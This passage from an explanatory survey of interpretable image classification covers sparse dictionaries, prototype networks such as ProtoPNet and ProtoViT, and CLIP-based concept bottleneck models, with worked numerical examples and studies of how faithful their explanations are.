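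*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) instead requires each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. This prevents entries from pointing to parts of the latent space that contain no data, and makes the dictionaries of image models much more stable between runs. A slightly relaxed version also reconstructs activations about as well as ordinary autoencoders.

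Liu and colleagues try to fix the meaning of the codes in advance. They assume that text arises from hidden concepts such as tense or sentiment, and show that under certain conditions a language model's embedding is approximately a weighted sum of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities. Their method tries to recover these logarithms, but applies the sparsity penalty to the probabilities. A concept that is certainly present has a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so penalising the logarithms would push concepts towards being present.

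The theory gives each code a clear interpretation, which ordinary autoencoders lack. But it assumes that human-interpretable concepts generate the text and that the text almost completely determines those concepts, so it can't show that a network's concepts are ones that people have.

An easy precaution is to fit the dictionary several times and trust only the concepts that recur. A good completeness score can't replace this check, because two dictionaries can both reconstruct every activation and still yield different explanations of the same prediction.

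### New concepts from a chess program

The best argument for discovering concepts in the latent space is a case in which people learned something from it. Schut and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that human players don't already use and so could not have put on a list of attributes.

AlphaZero considers many continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the embeddings along the continuation it chose with those along continuations it rejected. They then looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero coordinates as possible, such that

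v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

holds at each step of the comparison. The result is a dictionary entry of a kind, but the search ties it to the program's choices instead of to the reconstruction of its activations.

Most directions that satisfy such inequalities are not useful, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept. If it then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions for that concept, they considered the concept teachable. They also kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than games between people.

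Four grandmasters first solved chess positions for several concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to more positions for the same concepts, and finally solved new ones. All four did better in the last round than in the first.

The study addresses each of the doubts about discovered concepts. The grandmasters applied what they had learned to new positions, which is better evidence of understanding than a one-word label. The concepts came from the difference between moves the program chose and moves it rejected. Non-uniqueness matters less here, because a concept that improves a player's moves is useful even if another run of the search would have found a different one.

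But four players is a very small sample, and they might have improved partly because they had practised on unusual positions or become used to AlphaZero's style. A comparison group that studied solutions unrelated to the concepts would help separate these effects. The grandmasters also saw moves and not the direction v, so each may have formed a somewhat different idea of the concept. In chess, a strong program can check whether the pupil's new move is good, but most fields lack such a test. An ornithologist who looks at cluster 7, for example, has no comparable way to check whether she has understood it.

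## Prototypes taken from training examples

A prototype is a training example or a piece of one, so it comes with its own picture, whereas an analyst who finds a cluster in the latent space has to choose pictures to illustrate it. The explanation takes the form "this beak looks like that beak". Some researchers use the word "prototype" for examples that summarise a dataset, and others use it for whole images or parts of images that a network stores and compares with each new input.

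### Examples that summarise a dataset

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, introduced MMD-critic, which looks for prototypes with a low maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the collection they represent. Let k(a, b) be a function that is high when a and b are similar. Then

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) − 2 × mean k(x, p) + mean k(p, p′),

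where x and x′ range over the collection, and p and p′ over the prototypes.

Suppose a collection has eight photographs of adult albatrosses and two of chicks, and k is 1 for two photographs from the same group and 0 for two from different groups. The first mean is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With one adult as the only prototype, MMD² is 0.68 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.08. With one chick it is 0.68 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.28, so the method picks an adult.

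A user who sees only this prototype might conclude that the collection has no chicks. MMD-critic therefore also selects "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent poorly. In a pilot study, the prototypes and criticisms helped people understand and reason about the data.

MMD-critic describes only the data. A network can instead compare each new input with its prototypes as a step in making its prediction.

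### Whole images inside a network

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a network that turns an image into an embedding, computes the squared distance from that embedding to each of a few stored vectors, and calculates the class scores as weighted sums of these distances. A decoder turns the stored vectors into pictures that people can look at.

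Two terms in the training loss keep the prototypes realistic and varied. The first is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training embedding, and the second is the average squared distance from each training embedding to the nearest prototype. If the training embeddings are 0, 1 and 9 and the prototypes are 0 and 1, the first term is zero, but the second is 64/3, or about 21.3, because no prototype is near 9. When Li and colleagues left out the first term, the decoded pictures no longer looked like real images. When they left out the second, some prototypes resembled each other and the set did not cover the data.

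The design reduced accuracy only slightly on simple images. With 15 prototypes, the network classified 99.22 per cent of handwritten test digits correctly, against 99.23 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network. It recognised the viewing angle in computer-generated pictures of cars with 93.5 per cent accuracy, against 94.2 per cent for a version without the interpretable parts.

The decoded car prototypes all had the same average colour. Li and colleagues infer that the network had learned to ignore colour, which doesn't help to determine a car's angle, and they could not have inferred this from a real photograph of a red car.

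However, the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *This Looks Like That*. A whole-image prototype also doesn't show which part of the image matters. Their network, ProtoPNet, stores pieces of real training photographs instead.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

ProtoPNet's convolutional layers turn a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image. Each vector has 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The network also stores ten prototype vectors of the same length for each class, which makes 2,000 in total for the 200 species in the bird dataset CUB.

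Let d² be the squared distance between a patch's vector and a prototype. Their similarity is

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity falls quickly as the distance grows:

| d² | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | log(1 / 0.0001) = 9.21 |
| 1 | log(2 / 1.0001) = 0.69 |
| 9 | log(10 / 9.0001) = 0.11 |

The network computes this similarity for all 49 patches and keeps the highest value, so a beak can match a prototype anywhere in the photograph. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.5 to a head prototype, and its wing has one of 4.4 to a wing prototype. With ε = 0.0001, the squared distances behind these scores would be about 0.0014 and 0.012. The second is almost nine times the first, which a user wouldn't guess from the scores.

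The last layer is a weighted sum. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Suppose a photograph has similarities of 4 and 2 to two albatross prototypes and 1 to a gull prototype. The class scores are then

albatross: 4 + 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 5.5
gull: 1 − 0.5 × (4 + 2) = −2.

*Beyond L₂* (2026) gives the same general form for prototype networks that measure similarity in other ways. These networks find the best-matching patch for each prototype, then add up the weighted matches.

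### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training has three stages.

1. With the last layer fixed, learn the convolutional layers and the prototype vectors together.
2. Replace each prototype vector with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same class.
3. With everything else fixed, adjust the last layer.

The loss in the first stage adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong classes:

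L = L_class + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep.

The cluster term Clst is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training photograph and any prototype of the photograph's class, averaged over the training set. The separation term Sep is the negative of the same average, computed with the prototypes of all other classes. The network can therefore lower its loss by moving some patch of each albatross photograph towards an albatross prototype and all the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species.

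Suppose a photograph's two smallest distances are 0.2 and 1.5. With the weights Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) used in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, the photograph adds 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.08 × 1.5 = 0.04 to the average.

The second stage replaces each prototype vector, a point learned in training, with the embedding of one patch from one training photograph. The prototype can then be shown as that patch. Chen and colleagues prove that the replacement cannot change a correct prediction if the vectors move only a little and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. The required gap is large. With ten prototypes per class, it must exceed 20 × log 2, or about 13.9. The theorem also assumes that each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class.

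The third stage pushes the weights between different classes towards 0. If the weights within each class stay at 1, the scores in the example become 6 for the albatross and 1 for the gull. The explanation is then easier to follow because the network relies less on reasons such as "it is a gull because it does not have an albatross's head".

Chen and colleagues tested six versions of ProtoPNet on cropped CUB photographs, with accuracy ranging from 76.1 to 80.2 per cent. Two versions were more accurate than the corresponding ordinary networks, and the others were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate. Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent but tripled the number of prototypes to 30 per species.

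For one of the prototypes, the closest patches in both training and test photographs all showed heads of black-footed albatrosses.

### Sharing prototypes and other changes to the design

Giving each species ten prototypes is wasteful when several species have the same kind of wing. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) review 53 papers in *This looks like what?* and link this fixed allocation to the many redundant prototypes in early models. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes so that several classes can use one, while ProtoPool assigns prototypes to classes from a common pool. Sharing also changes what a prototype can represent, because a beak that counts as evidence for both albatrosses and gulls is closer to the attribute "hooked beak" than to a typical part of one species.

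ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Each node tests whether a particular part is present, and the user can follow the path to the species. Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several smaller parts that can shift relative to each other, which helps when the same bird appears in different poses.

PIP-Net leaves out the replacement step. Each coordinate of a patch's embedding serves as a prototype, and the user sees training patches in which that coordinate is high. During training, the network receives two altered copies of each photograph and learns to give matching patches the same prototype. The loss for a patch is −log(z′ · z″), where z′ and z″ are its scores in the two copies. Scores of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give a loss of −log 0.74 = 0.30, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give −log 0.18 = 1.71.

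PIP-Net's prototypes are hard to distinguish from unsupervised directions with example patches, since no single training patch determines the score.

Later networks are more accurate than ProtoPNet. ProtoViT, from 2024, uses a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small squares and relates them to each other. Each prototype consists of up to four squares, and the similarity is the sum of their cosine similarities, so its maximum is 4. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested three versions of ProtoViT on CUB for *Birds look like cars* and measured accuracies between 84.5 and 87.2 per cent. ProtoPNet reached 76 to 80 per cent, but the underlying networks are different, so the comparison doesn't show that the prototypes improved.

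Elhadri and colleagues found fewer papers on these models from 2024 and 2025 than from 2023, but work continues. *OPAL* (2026), for example, replaces ProtoPNet's several training stages with one.

### A patch shows too much

A prototype may not meet condition 1, a recognisable meaning, even though the user can see it. As with a saliency map, a picture of a hooked, dark, shiny beak shows all three properties at once, and the network may have matched only one of them. ProtoPNet's second picture helps the user identify the matched property only if the two patches differ in some respects.

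The rectangles that show the prototypes can add to the confusion. In one application, the task was to distinguish higher from lower house prices using photographs of neighbourhoods, and the rectangles were so large that each contained several things that might have mattered.

Ma and colleagues proposed in 2023 to illustrate each prototype with several patches instead of one. If the patches show hooked beaks in different colours, the user can rule out colour as the shared feature. This works less well when the patches come from one species. The heads of black-footed albatrosses share a colour, a shape and a texture, so extra patches showing them add little information. Elhadri and colleagues add that the user still has to work out what the patches have in common, as with an unnamed cluster.

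*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a way to measure how much properties such as colour, shape and texture matter in a trained ProtoPNet. The method changes one property of the image at a time and records how much the similarity to the prototype falls. Suppose a beak's similarity to a prototype is 4.0, and it falls to 3.8 when the colour changes and to 1.5 when the shape changes. Shape then matters much more than colour for this match. The test can only measure properties that someone has chosen to vary, so it again relies on a list of human-defined attributes, though the list is short and requires no labelling.

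A newer network, LucidPPN, shows users the role of colour as part of its explanation, but it doesn't separate shape from texture.

Researchers also use labelled body parts to check whether a prototype has a consistent meaning. PIP-Net defines purity as the share of a prototype's patches that overlap the same part. If nine out of ten patches contain a beak, the purity is 0.9. EPIC uses the same term for a different measure. PIP-Net's purity can reveal that a prototype responds to both beaks and feet, but a prototype that responds only to the colour of beaks can still get a perfect score.

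Experts can sometimes say what a prototype means. When researchers trained PIP-Net to detect fractures in x-rays, some of its prototypes matched categories in the Weber classification, which doctors already use for ankle fractures. Elhadri and colleagues also report less encouraging medical results, in which networks learned many irrelevant prototypes and few pure ones.

### When similar patches look different

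Condition 2 requires the similarity score to reflect how similar the patches look to the user. A person who reads "this looks like that" expects patches that look alike to score high and patches that look different to score low. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both expectations on ProtoPNets trained on CUB.

In the first experiment, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that closely matched a sensible part of it, such as the bird's head. They then searched for a small change to the pixels that would lower the similarity there and raise it elsewhere. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one case, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had before, and the network still predicted the right species.

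To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues attacked the five most similar prototypes in each of 200 photographs. They counted an attack as successful if any of the five moved to the wrong place. The attack succeeded on 99.5 per cent of the photographs for one network and 93 per cent for another. Training on altered images reduced these rates to 34 and 27 per cent, but test accuracy fell from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent for the first network and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent for the second.

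Someone has to design this noise, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary photographs mislead users. It does show that a high score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance.

The second experiment used a flaw that could easily occur in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, left the other 100 species alone, and trained new networks. The compressed photographs look almost the same as the originals to people. When the researchers gave the networks uncompressed versions of test photographs from the first 100 species, the similarity to the best-matching prototypes dropped sharply. The ranking of the prototypes also changed, which a uniform change of scale would not cause.

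Accuracy shows how much the networks had come to rely on compression:

| Network | Test photographs compressed as in training | Original test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Image compression is a useful cue because it rules out half of the species, but an explanation that shows two similar bird heads would not reveal it. An ornithologist would look for a resemblance in the beak or the eye and probably find one. The same could happen with x-rays from two hospitals if their machines leave different traces in the images.

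Randomly compressing half of the training photographs of each species removed most of the problem. Accuracy on the original test photographs was between 76.3 and 77.7 per cent, and the similarities changed much less between versions of the same photograph. This remedy is easy to apply, but a developer first has to suspect that compression is causing the problem.

People and networks also disagree about which parts of ordinary photographs look alike. HIVE, a large user study from 2022, compared prototype networks with Grad-CAM, a common type of saliency map. Elhadri and colleagues cite its measurements of human and model similarity as evidence of a clear mismatch. In one HIVE example, a ProtoTree gives similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person. The study also documented confirmation bias. A user who already believes the prediction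 can usually find something two patches have in common, so users' approval is weak evidence that the network made the same comparison.

### Identifying birds by their resemblance to cars

Baniecki and Biecek tested how much a network's accuracy depends on having sensible prototypes. They trained ProtoViT to recognise the birds in CUB, replaced every prototype with the most similar piece of a photograph from Stanford Cars, and then fine-tuned the model. They repeated the experiment with photographs of 13 bird species that do not appear in CUB.

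| Version of ProtoViT | Prototypes from CUB | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The two larger models lost at most 2.5 percentage points of accuracy when they used prototypes from car images to classify birds. For a photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, the strongest reason was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes seemed to match black wings with black car doors, or orange feathers with orange paint.

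One possible explanation is that stored vectors work like landmarks. On a flat map, the distances to three landmarks that aren't in a straight line are enough to work out a position, whatever the landmarks look like. Similarities to 2,000 car parts may likewise preserve most of the information in a bird's embedding, and the last layer can learn to use it. A cruder version of the experiment supports this. When Baniecki and Biecek randomly assigned car photographs to bird species and took each prototype from its assigned photographs, the models still reached 69 to 77 per cent. Choosing the most similar car parts improved this by about 9 points on average, so the closeness of the new vectors to the old ones also matters.

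Some of the matches make sense. An eye and a headlight are both round and shiny, and "round and shiny" could be a good concept for recognising an auklet. But a user can't tell from the picture that this is the concept. In an unmodified ProtoViT, the same vector might come with a picture of another auklet's eye, and the user would think the network recognises eyes.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that the experiment reveals an inherent flaw in prototype networks, but the result is somewhat narrower. It shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful, though the original bird prototypes may still have been. The attack also depends on the step that replaces vectors with training patches, so in this form it doesn't apply to PIP-Net.

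As a safeguard, PIP-Net can abstain when no prototype matches. But when Baniecki and Biecek gave bird photographs to PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions or x-rays, the networks classified about 65 per cent of them as in-distribution and never abstained.

### The box and the score

Prototype networks do best on condition 3, dependence, because the class score in a network like ProtoPNet is exactly the weighted sum of the similarities. To see how much a prototype contributes, the user has to multiply its similarity by its weight. A prototype with a similarity of 6 and a weight of 0.5 contributes only 3, so it can add less to the score than a weaker match with a larger weight.

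The boxes ProtoPNet draws to show where a prototype matches are less reliable than its calculations. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, then draws the smallest rectangle around the pixels with values in the top 5 per cent. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the top 5 per cent is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50 × 50 square. Because the threshold is relative to each photograph, ProtoPNet always draws a box, even if nothing in the photograph resembles the prototype. If the high values lie in two separate places, the box also includes everything between them.

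A more basic problem is that a grid cell can describe more than the pixels beneath it. Convolutional layers repeatedly combine information from neighbouring places, so the vector for the cell over the beak can also depend on the wings or the water. The box may therefore not mark the region that produced the score.

Elhadri and colleagues list this spatial misalignment as an open problem in the field. To study it, Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the faithfulness of different ways of drawing the patches in ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and Sacha and colleagues measured the misalignment using small adversarial changes.

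An analyst can check this by covering everything outside the box and recomputing the similarity. If the similarity falls from 5 to 1, much of the evidence came from outside the box. As with other masking tests, the unfamiliar blank area may cause some of the drop, so replacing the surroundings with those of another photograph would be better.

### Removing bad prototypes

Each prototype adds its own share to a class score, so a person who finds a bad one can delete it. Suppose a photograph gets an albatross score of 9, with 4 from a beak prototype, 2 from a wing and 3 from a patch of open water. Deleting the water prototype lowers the score to 6. Because this changes the model, it also removes the prototype's contribution to every other photograph's score, whereas correcting an attribute in a concept bottleneck model usually affects only one prediction.

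Chen and colleagues automated part of the process by pruning prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, because they found that these usually show background. This rule would keep a prototype of the water behind the albatrosses if no other species in the training data appeared over open sea, because all the nearest patches would then come from albatross photographs.

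Finding such cases takes a person who knows that water isn't part of a bird. In ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli and colleagues introduced in 2023, people inspect the prototypes and remove those that represent a misleading cue. Another method collects people's preferences among prototypes, trains a separate model to predict those preferences, and uses that model's ratings to reweight, reselect and retrain the prototypes.

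Both methods need prototypes with a clear meaning. If one prototype responds to both a hooked beak and the water behind it, deleting it removes the useful beak cue, while keeping it lets the water continue to influence the prediction. Redundancy is also a problem, because if a second prototype responds to water, deleting the first removes only part of the water's influence, and a network that continues training may learn the cue again.

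Inspecting the remaining patches is therefore not enough to show that an edit worked. A developer could instead test the edited network on birds pasted onto new backgrounds, as Koh and colleagues did with bottleneck models, and check whether it still classifies albatrosses correctly without the sea behind them.

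## Concepts written as text and matched to images

A textual concept is a written phrase, such as "a seabird with a large hooked beak", whereas a prototype comes with a picture but no words. Language models can write such phrases for any list of classes, and image-and-text models can score how well each phrase fits an image, so nobody has to label attributes by hand.

### How CLIP compares a picture with a phrase

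Most of these methods rely on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, whose embeddings have the same number of dimensions. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the web. Each training step takes a large batch of image-caption pairs and adjusts both networks to increase the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption relative to mismatched images and captions in the batch.

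Suppose the albatross photograph has a similarity of 0.31 to its own caption and 0.26 to the caption of a crow. CLIP multiplies similarities by a learned factor of up to 100 before converting them to probabilities. With a factor of 100, the odds in favour of the right caption are

e^(100 × (0.31 − 0.26)) = e^5 ≈ 148 to 1.

A gap of 0.05 is therefore enough for an almost perfect answer, so training does little to widen it. This helps explain why texts that fit a picture and texts that don't often score within a few hundredths of each other.

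The score measures how well a text would serve as the picture's caption compared with other texts, not the probability that each part of the text is true. People who post a photograph of an albatross usually name the bird and seldom mention its beak, so training does little to make the score for "a large hooked beak" depend on the beak.

### LaBo: describe, select, weigh

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, introduced LaBo, a concept bottleneck model whose concepts are phrases from the language model GPT-3. The developer takes four steps:

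1. Prompt GPT-3 with questions about each class until there are 500 sentences per class. Another language model splits the sentences into short phrases, and a text search deletes the class names.
2. Select the same number of phrases for every class.
3. Score each phrase on each photograph with the dot product of their CLIP embeddings, which equals the cosine similarity if both embeddings have length 1.
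4. Fit a linear layer that turns the phrase scores into class scores.

The selection in step 2 maximises a weighted sum of two quantities, discriminability and coverage.

A phrase has high discriminability if it fits the photographs of only a few classes. To compute it, LaBo averages the phrase's scores over the photographs of each class, divides each average by their total to get a share p, and sums p × ln p over the classes. Averages of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 for three species give shares of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 and a discriminability of −1.085. A phrase that fits all three equally gets −1.099, the lowest possible value, so LaBo ranks the first phrase higher.

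Coverage discourages repetition among the selected phrases. LaBo computes it by taking each candidate phrase's similarity to the closest selected phrase and adding these similarities up. Suppose the candidates are "large hooked beak", "big curved bill" and "dark brown wings". The two beak phrases have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.5 to the wing phrase. Selecting both beak phrases gives 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, while selecting one of them and the wing phrase gives 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9. For both quantities, the gain from adding a phrase never increases as the selection grows, so LaBo can add the best remaining phrase at each step and still come within a fixed factor of the optimum.

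The linear layer doesn't start from scratch either. If GPT-3 wrote a phrase about albatrosses, its weight for that class starts high.

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear classifier on the same CLIP image embeddings, using 11 datasets, including ones of birds, skin tumours and satellite photographs. With one training photograph per class, LaBo's average accuracy was 63.4 per cent, against 51.7 per cent for the linear classifier. With all the training data, LaBo was slightly less accurate, at 85.7 per cent against 87.4 per cent. The descriptions evidently provide information about the classes that a single photograph does not.

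### Label-free CBM: teach another network the scores

LaBo runs CLIP on every new photograph. Label-free CBM, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses CLIP only during training and adds a bottleneck to a network the developer chooses.

Oikarinen and colleagues also start with GPT-3. They prompt it for the key features of a class, things commonly associated with it, and broader categories it belongs to, as described in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025). For the albatross, the answers might be "a hooked beak", "the ocean" and "a seabird". The researchers then discard phrases that are too long, that nearly repeat a class name or another phrase, or that CLIP hardly detects in the training photographs.

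The developer then fits one weight vector per phrase, so that a weighted sum of the entries in the network's embedding h(x) follows CLIP's score for that phrase across the training photographs. To do this, the developer rescales the weighted sums and CLIP's scores to each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every number, and maximises the cosine similarity between the two lists. Cubing emphasises photographs with extreme scores. A rescaled score of 2 becomes 8 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.125, so the first is 64 times the second instead of four times. The developer drops any phrase whose CLIP scores can't be reproduced from the network's embedding on photographs held back from the fitting.

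Finally, the developer fits a linear layer with a penalty that sets most of its weights to 0, which leaves roughly 30 phrases for each class.

Oikarinen and colleagues replace the human labels in an ordinary concept bottleneck model with CLIP's similarity scores. If CLIP's score for a phrase depends on the wrong property, the fitted weight vector will tend to depend on that property too.

### The albatross photograph

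Suppose a model of this kind uses three phrases and gives the following scores to a photograph of a black-footed albatross and one of a herring gull. The last two columns contain its weights for the two species.

| Phrase | Albatross photograph | Gull photograph | Weight for albatross | Weight for gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a seabird with a large hooked beak" | 0.31 | 0.28 | 20 | 20 |
| "dark brown wings and back" | 0.27 | 0.23 | 60 | −60 |
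| "a pale grey back" | 0.22 | 0.26 | −60 | 60 |

For the albatross photograph, the class scores are

albatross: 20 × 0.31 + 60 × 0.27 − 60 × 0.22 = 9.2
gull: 20 × 0.31 − 60 × 0.27 + 60 × 0.22 = 3.2.

The difference of 6 gives the albatross a probability of 99.8 per cent. For the gull photograph, the class scores are 3.8 for the albatross and 7.4 for the gull, which gives the gull a probability of 97 per cent. The model predicts a different species for each photograph with high confidence, although no phrase score differs by more than 0.04 between them.

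The weights have to be large because CLIP's scores are so close together, but large weights amplify CLIP's errors as well as its correct distinctions. If an unusual background shifted each of the gull's two plumage scores by 0.02 in the wrong direction, to 0.25 and 0.24, the model would classify the gull as an albatross.

The beak phrase has the highest score, but it adds 6.2 to both the albatross's and the gull's totals, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A user who sees only the reasons for the predicted class would overestimate the beak's importance. An explanation that subtracts the runner-up's contributions would avoid this.

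### What the phrases save

Generated phrases remove the need to label attributes, so the developer needs only the class names and photographs labelled by class. Researchers could therefore build such models for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over a million photographs.

Changing the vocabulary also takes little work. If a medical researcher discovers a new sign of a disease, she can describe it in a phrase, and CLIP will score it on every existing image. When the phrases change, a developer using LaBo only has to refit the linear layer, so Du and colleagues exaggerate in LaBo's case when they say that existing models need full retraining. A developer using Label-free CBM also has to learn weight vectors for the new phrases.

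Du and colleagues reduce the work further by training a small network that takes a phrase's text embedding and returns its weight for every class, so it can produce weights for phrases that weren't used in training. After one more pass through the training data, the model works well with an entirely new vocabulary. With its original vocabulary of about 28 phrases per class and a ResNet-50 classifier, it correctly identified 63.5 per cent of the birds in CUB, against 56.9 per cent for Label-free CBM.

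### Phrases that are false, invisible or vague

Although the phrases are in ordinary language, some may not meet condition 1, that a person can tell which property the concept stands for. In a human evaluation, annotators found LaBo's phrases largely understandable, visual and factual, and more factual than sentences from Wikipedia or the dictionary database WordNet. But a bottleneck can contain thousands of phrases, so even a small share of exceptions could mean many unclear concepts.

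Some of the phrases that language models write are false. When Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to describe the flower "bird of paradise", it described birds. They fixed this by adjusting the prompt, but someone has to notice such errors first, and accuracy won't reveal them. Suppose a language model wrongly gives the albatross "a bright red throat". If CLIP scores this phrase slightly higher for albatrosses than for gulls, the final layer can use the difference to improve its predictions. LaBo's selection rule does little to filter out false phrases, because it favors phrases that CLIP associates with few classes and doesn't check whether they are true.

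Other phrases describe things that a photograph can't show, such as that an albatross "mates for life", but CLIP still returns a score for them. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, note that some phrases in popular models are irrelevant or not visual but still affect the predictions.

Vague phrases are harder to filter out. Poeta and colleagues give "A bird with bright feathers" as a phrase that could help identify a parrot. The phrase is true, visual and easy to read, but it also describes kingfishers and hundreds of other species. If it has a large weight for one kind of parrot, the model is probably using something more specific than the phrase describes.

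### Whether the score responds to the beak

Condition 2 is that the score tracks the property. CLIP could fail this condition by recognising the species and giving a high score to any text that people associate with it. "A large hooked beak" could then score high for an albatross whose beak is hidden behind its wing.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, tested CLIP's scores for CUB's 312 attributes against the labels of individual photographs instead of the majority vote for each species. Two versions of CLIP had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. On SUN, a collection of scenes with 102 attributes, they reached about 0.74. CLIP thus seems better at recognizing attributes of whole scenes than details of birds.

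They also trained a linear layer to predict the bird attributes from the same CLIP image embeddings. Its AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.88, so the image embeddings contain much of the information, but matching them to the embeddings of the attribute names doesn't recover it. The wording may be part of the problem, because names such as "has back pattern solid" are not much like captions. Moayeri and colleagues had better results with CLIP's text embeddings on the attributes of RIVAL10, a dataset of common objects and animals.

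These poor attribute scores hardly affected the species predictions. The table compares two of Panousis and Marcos's models on CUB, both of which learn to pick a few attributes for each photograph. The last column shows precision, the share of picked attributes that the labels confirm.

| Source of the attribute scores | AUROC of the scores | Species accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's similarity to the attribute names | 0.57 | 76.4% | 18% |
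| Linear layer trained on attribute labels | 0.86 | 77.5% | 54% |

Label-free CBM did no better on precision when Panousis and Marcos gave it CUB's attributes as its phrases. It identified 70.1 per cent of the birds correctly. Its precision was 17 per cent, so roughly two of the 12 or so attributes it used per photograph were right. Two birds that Panousis and Marcos show as examples have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, which suggests that attributes picked at random would be right about 9 per cent of the time. They caution that Label-free CBM was designed for large generated vocabularies and may be at a disadvantage with a short fixed list.

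Panousis and Marcos showed 50 participants the attributes that a model had used to classify a photograph and asked whether they thought the classification was correct. Participants trusted models with high precision more (r = 0.94), but a model's actual accuracy had no significant relation to their trust. A combined measure of precision, accuracy and the share of unused attributes predicted trust slightly better than precision alone (r = 0.97). However, these correlations compare averages for a small number of models, so this difference may be due to chance.

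Debole and colleagues tested LaBo, Label-free CBM and the later model VLG-CBM on three datasets. They gave all three models the experts' concept descriptions, so bad phrases could not have caused any errors. The models' concept scores still differed noticeably from the expert labels on some tasks, and the models often predicted the right class despite poor concept scores.

One of Debole and colleagues' measures, disentanglement, addresses the problem of the hidden beak directly. They train a model to predict every true attribute from the concept scores and record how useful each score is for each attribute. Suppose there are two attributes, and 90 per cent of the "hooked beak" score's usefulness is in predicting beaks and 10 per cent in predicting wings. The disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of these shares, which is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. It would be 1 if the score helped only with beaks,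 and 0 if it helped equally with both. A score that responds to the species would help predict all the species' attributes and so get a low value. They found that accurate concept scores did not reliably do well on their other measures of quality.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains why CLIP's errors would matter less if they were random. Suppose a labelling model mislabels a random quarter of the beaks. A linear probe is then fitted to labels that mark 75 per cent of the hooked beaks and 25 per cent of the others as "hooked". Its scores move towards the middle, but the boundary between hooked and other beaks stays in place. If the labelling model instead labels beaks "hooked" whenever the image contains water, the probe learns to detect water.

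Their mathematical condition is that, for every attribute and every coordinate of the embedding, the average of

(assigned label − true label) × coordinate

must be 0. Suppose the four combinations of hooked or straight beak with water or no water are equally common, and the assigned label is 1 exactly when there is water. The label is then too high by 1 for straight beaks over water and too low by 1 for hooked beaks on land. For a coordinate that is 1 when there is water and 0 otherwise, the average is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. Because this isn't 0, the fitted probe differs from the one that true labels would give.

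An experiment tested this on pictures of simple shapes in different colours and textures, with 36 classes and known attributes. Two methods classified the pictures from the concept scores: a class layer trained on those scores, and a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the attributes are right. For example, the rule assigns a red striped square to the class of red striped squares.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained class layer | Fixed rule |
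|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% of them randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
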